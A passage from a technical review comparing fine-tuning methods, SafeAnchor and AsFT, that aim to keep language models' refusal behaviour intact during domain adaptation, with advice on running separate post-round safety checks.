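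This is strong evidence against using the weight difference as a filter that removes only harm. It is weaker evidence against SafeAnchor, which looks for directions that strongly affect refusals and protects them even if they serve other purposes too. Protecting shared directions can still help safety, but it should reduce domain performance if useful learning needs the same directions, and strict projection did reduce it.

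SafeAnchor's results also do not show that its subspace is specific to safety. The calibration set includes helpful answers to harmless requests, so the protected directions may partly represent normal chat behavior. A useful test would be to compute the eight strongest directions using only harmless conversations and protect those instead. If the model stayed just as safe, SafeAnchor would be preserving the original model's general behavior more than its refusals in particular.

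### Moves orthogonal to the alignment direction

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict subspace protection altogether. It defines the alignment direction d as the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's. Models still refused harmful requests after their weights were moved some distance along d, but moving them in a direction learned from harmful examples broke the refusals at a distance 13 to 67 times shorter, depending on the model. Those harmful directions were almost exactly orthogonal to d. AsFT therefore penalizes the part of each update that is orthogonal to d, whereas SafeAnchor makes updates orthogonal to its protected directions.

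The two methods use different safety directions. SafeAnchor protects the directions in which small changes affect refusals most, while d is the path that alignment training took. Suppose a model has three weights. The first lies along d and can change somewhat without harm, the second controls refusals and is very sensitive, and the third affects only medical knowledge. For a medical update of (1, 2, 2), the options are:

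| Method | Resulting update | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything orthogonal to d (AsFT, fully enforced) | (1, 0, 0) | Keeps refusals but learns no medicine |
| Remove the sensitive direction (SafeAnchor) | (1, 0, 2) | Keeps refusals and learns medicine |
| Remove the part along d | (0, 2, 2) | Learns medicine but damages refusals |

AsFT's finding is thus a good reason not to protect d and assume that every change orthogonal to it is safe, but it does not mean that every orthogonal change is harmful. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all directions are almost orthogonal to d, including those needed for medicine. The random directions in the paper had a cosine of only 0.0085 with d, so more than 99.99% of their squared length was orthogonal to it.

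For the same reason, AsFT's penalty covers almost the whole update and may work mainly by keeping it small. The paper's ablation cannot rule this out. Penalizing only the part of the update along d left harmful behavior high, but that penalty would hardly restrict the update. A run with an ordinary penalty on the size of the update would be a better comparison.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version that is much closer to subspace protection. It identifies harmful directions from harmful examples and keeps updates orthogonal to those directions. In tests where a tenth of the training data was harmful, this version lowered the average share of harmful answers from 14.8% to 9.0% without reducing task accuracy. The main version of AsFT lowered it to 3.2%. Training on 1,000 harmless news examples did little damage even with plain LoRA, which gave 2.4% harmful answers compared with 1.6% for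 AsFT.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes the different ways these methods define what they protect. Safe LoRA and AsFT use weight differences, while SaLoRA uses activations on safety prompts. A result for one kind of safety subspace does not necessarily apply to another.

### Checking safety after each round

Like the general test set, the safety prompts should be kept separate from the training data. They should also differ from any prompts used to decide when to repair the model. Guo and colleagues took both their monitoring prompts and their final refusal test from HarmBench, and they do not say that the two sets were different.

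The safety check should report refusals, truthfulness and bias separately, because an average can hide a collapse in one of them. It should also include harmless requests that sound risky, such as a question about safe medicine doses, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal score but be useless in a hospital.

Two hundred prompts are barely enough to detect a moderate decline. At a refusal rate of 91%, the standard error is about 2 points, and SafeAnchor's repair threshold is 4.6 points below that rate. As with the general checks, reusing the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. The developer should set the alarm relative to the original model, as SafeAnchor does, because a 5% alarm that compares each version with the previous one could miss a loss of 2 points per round.
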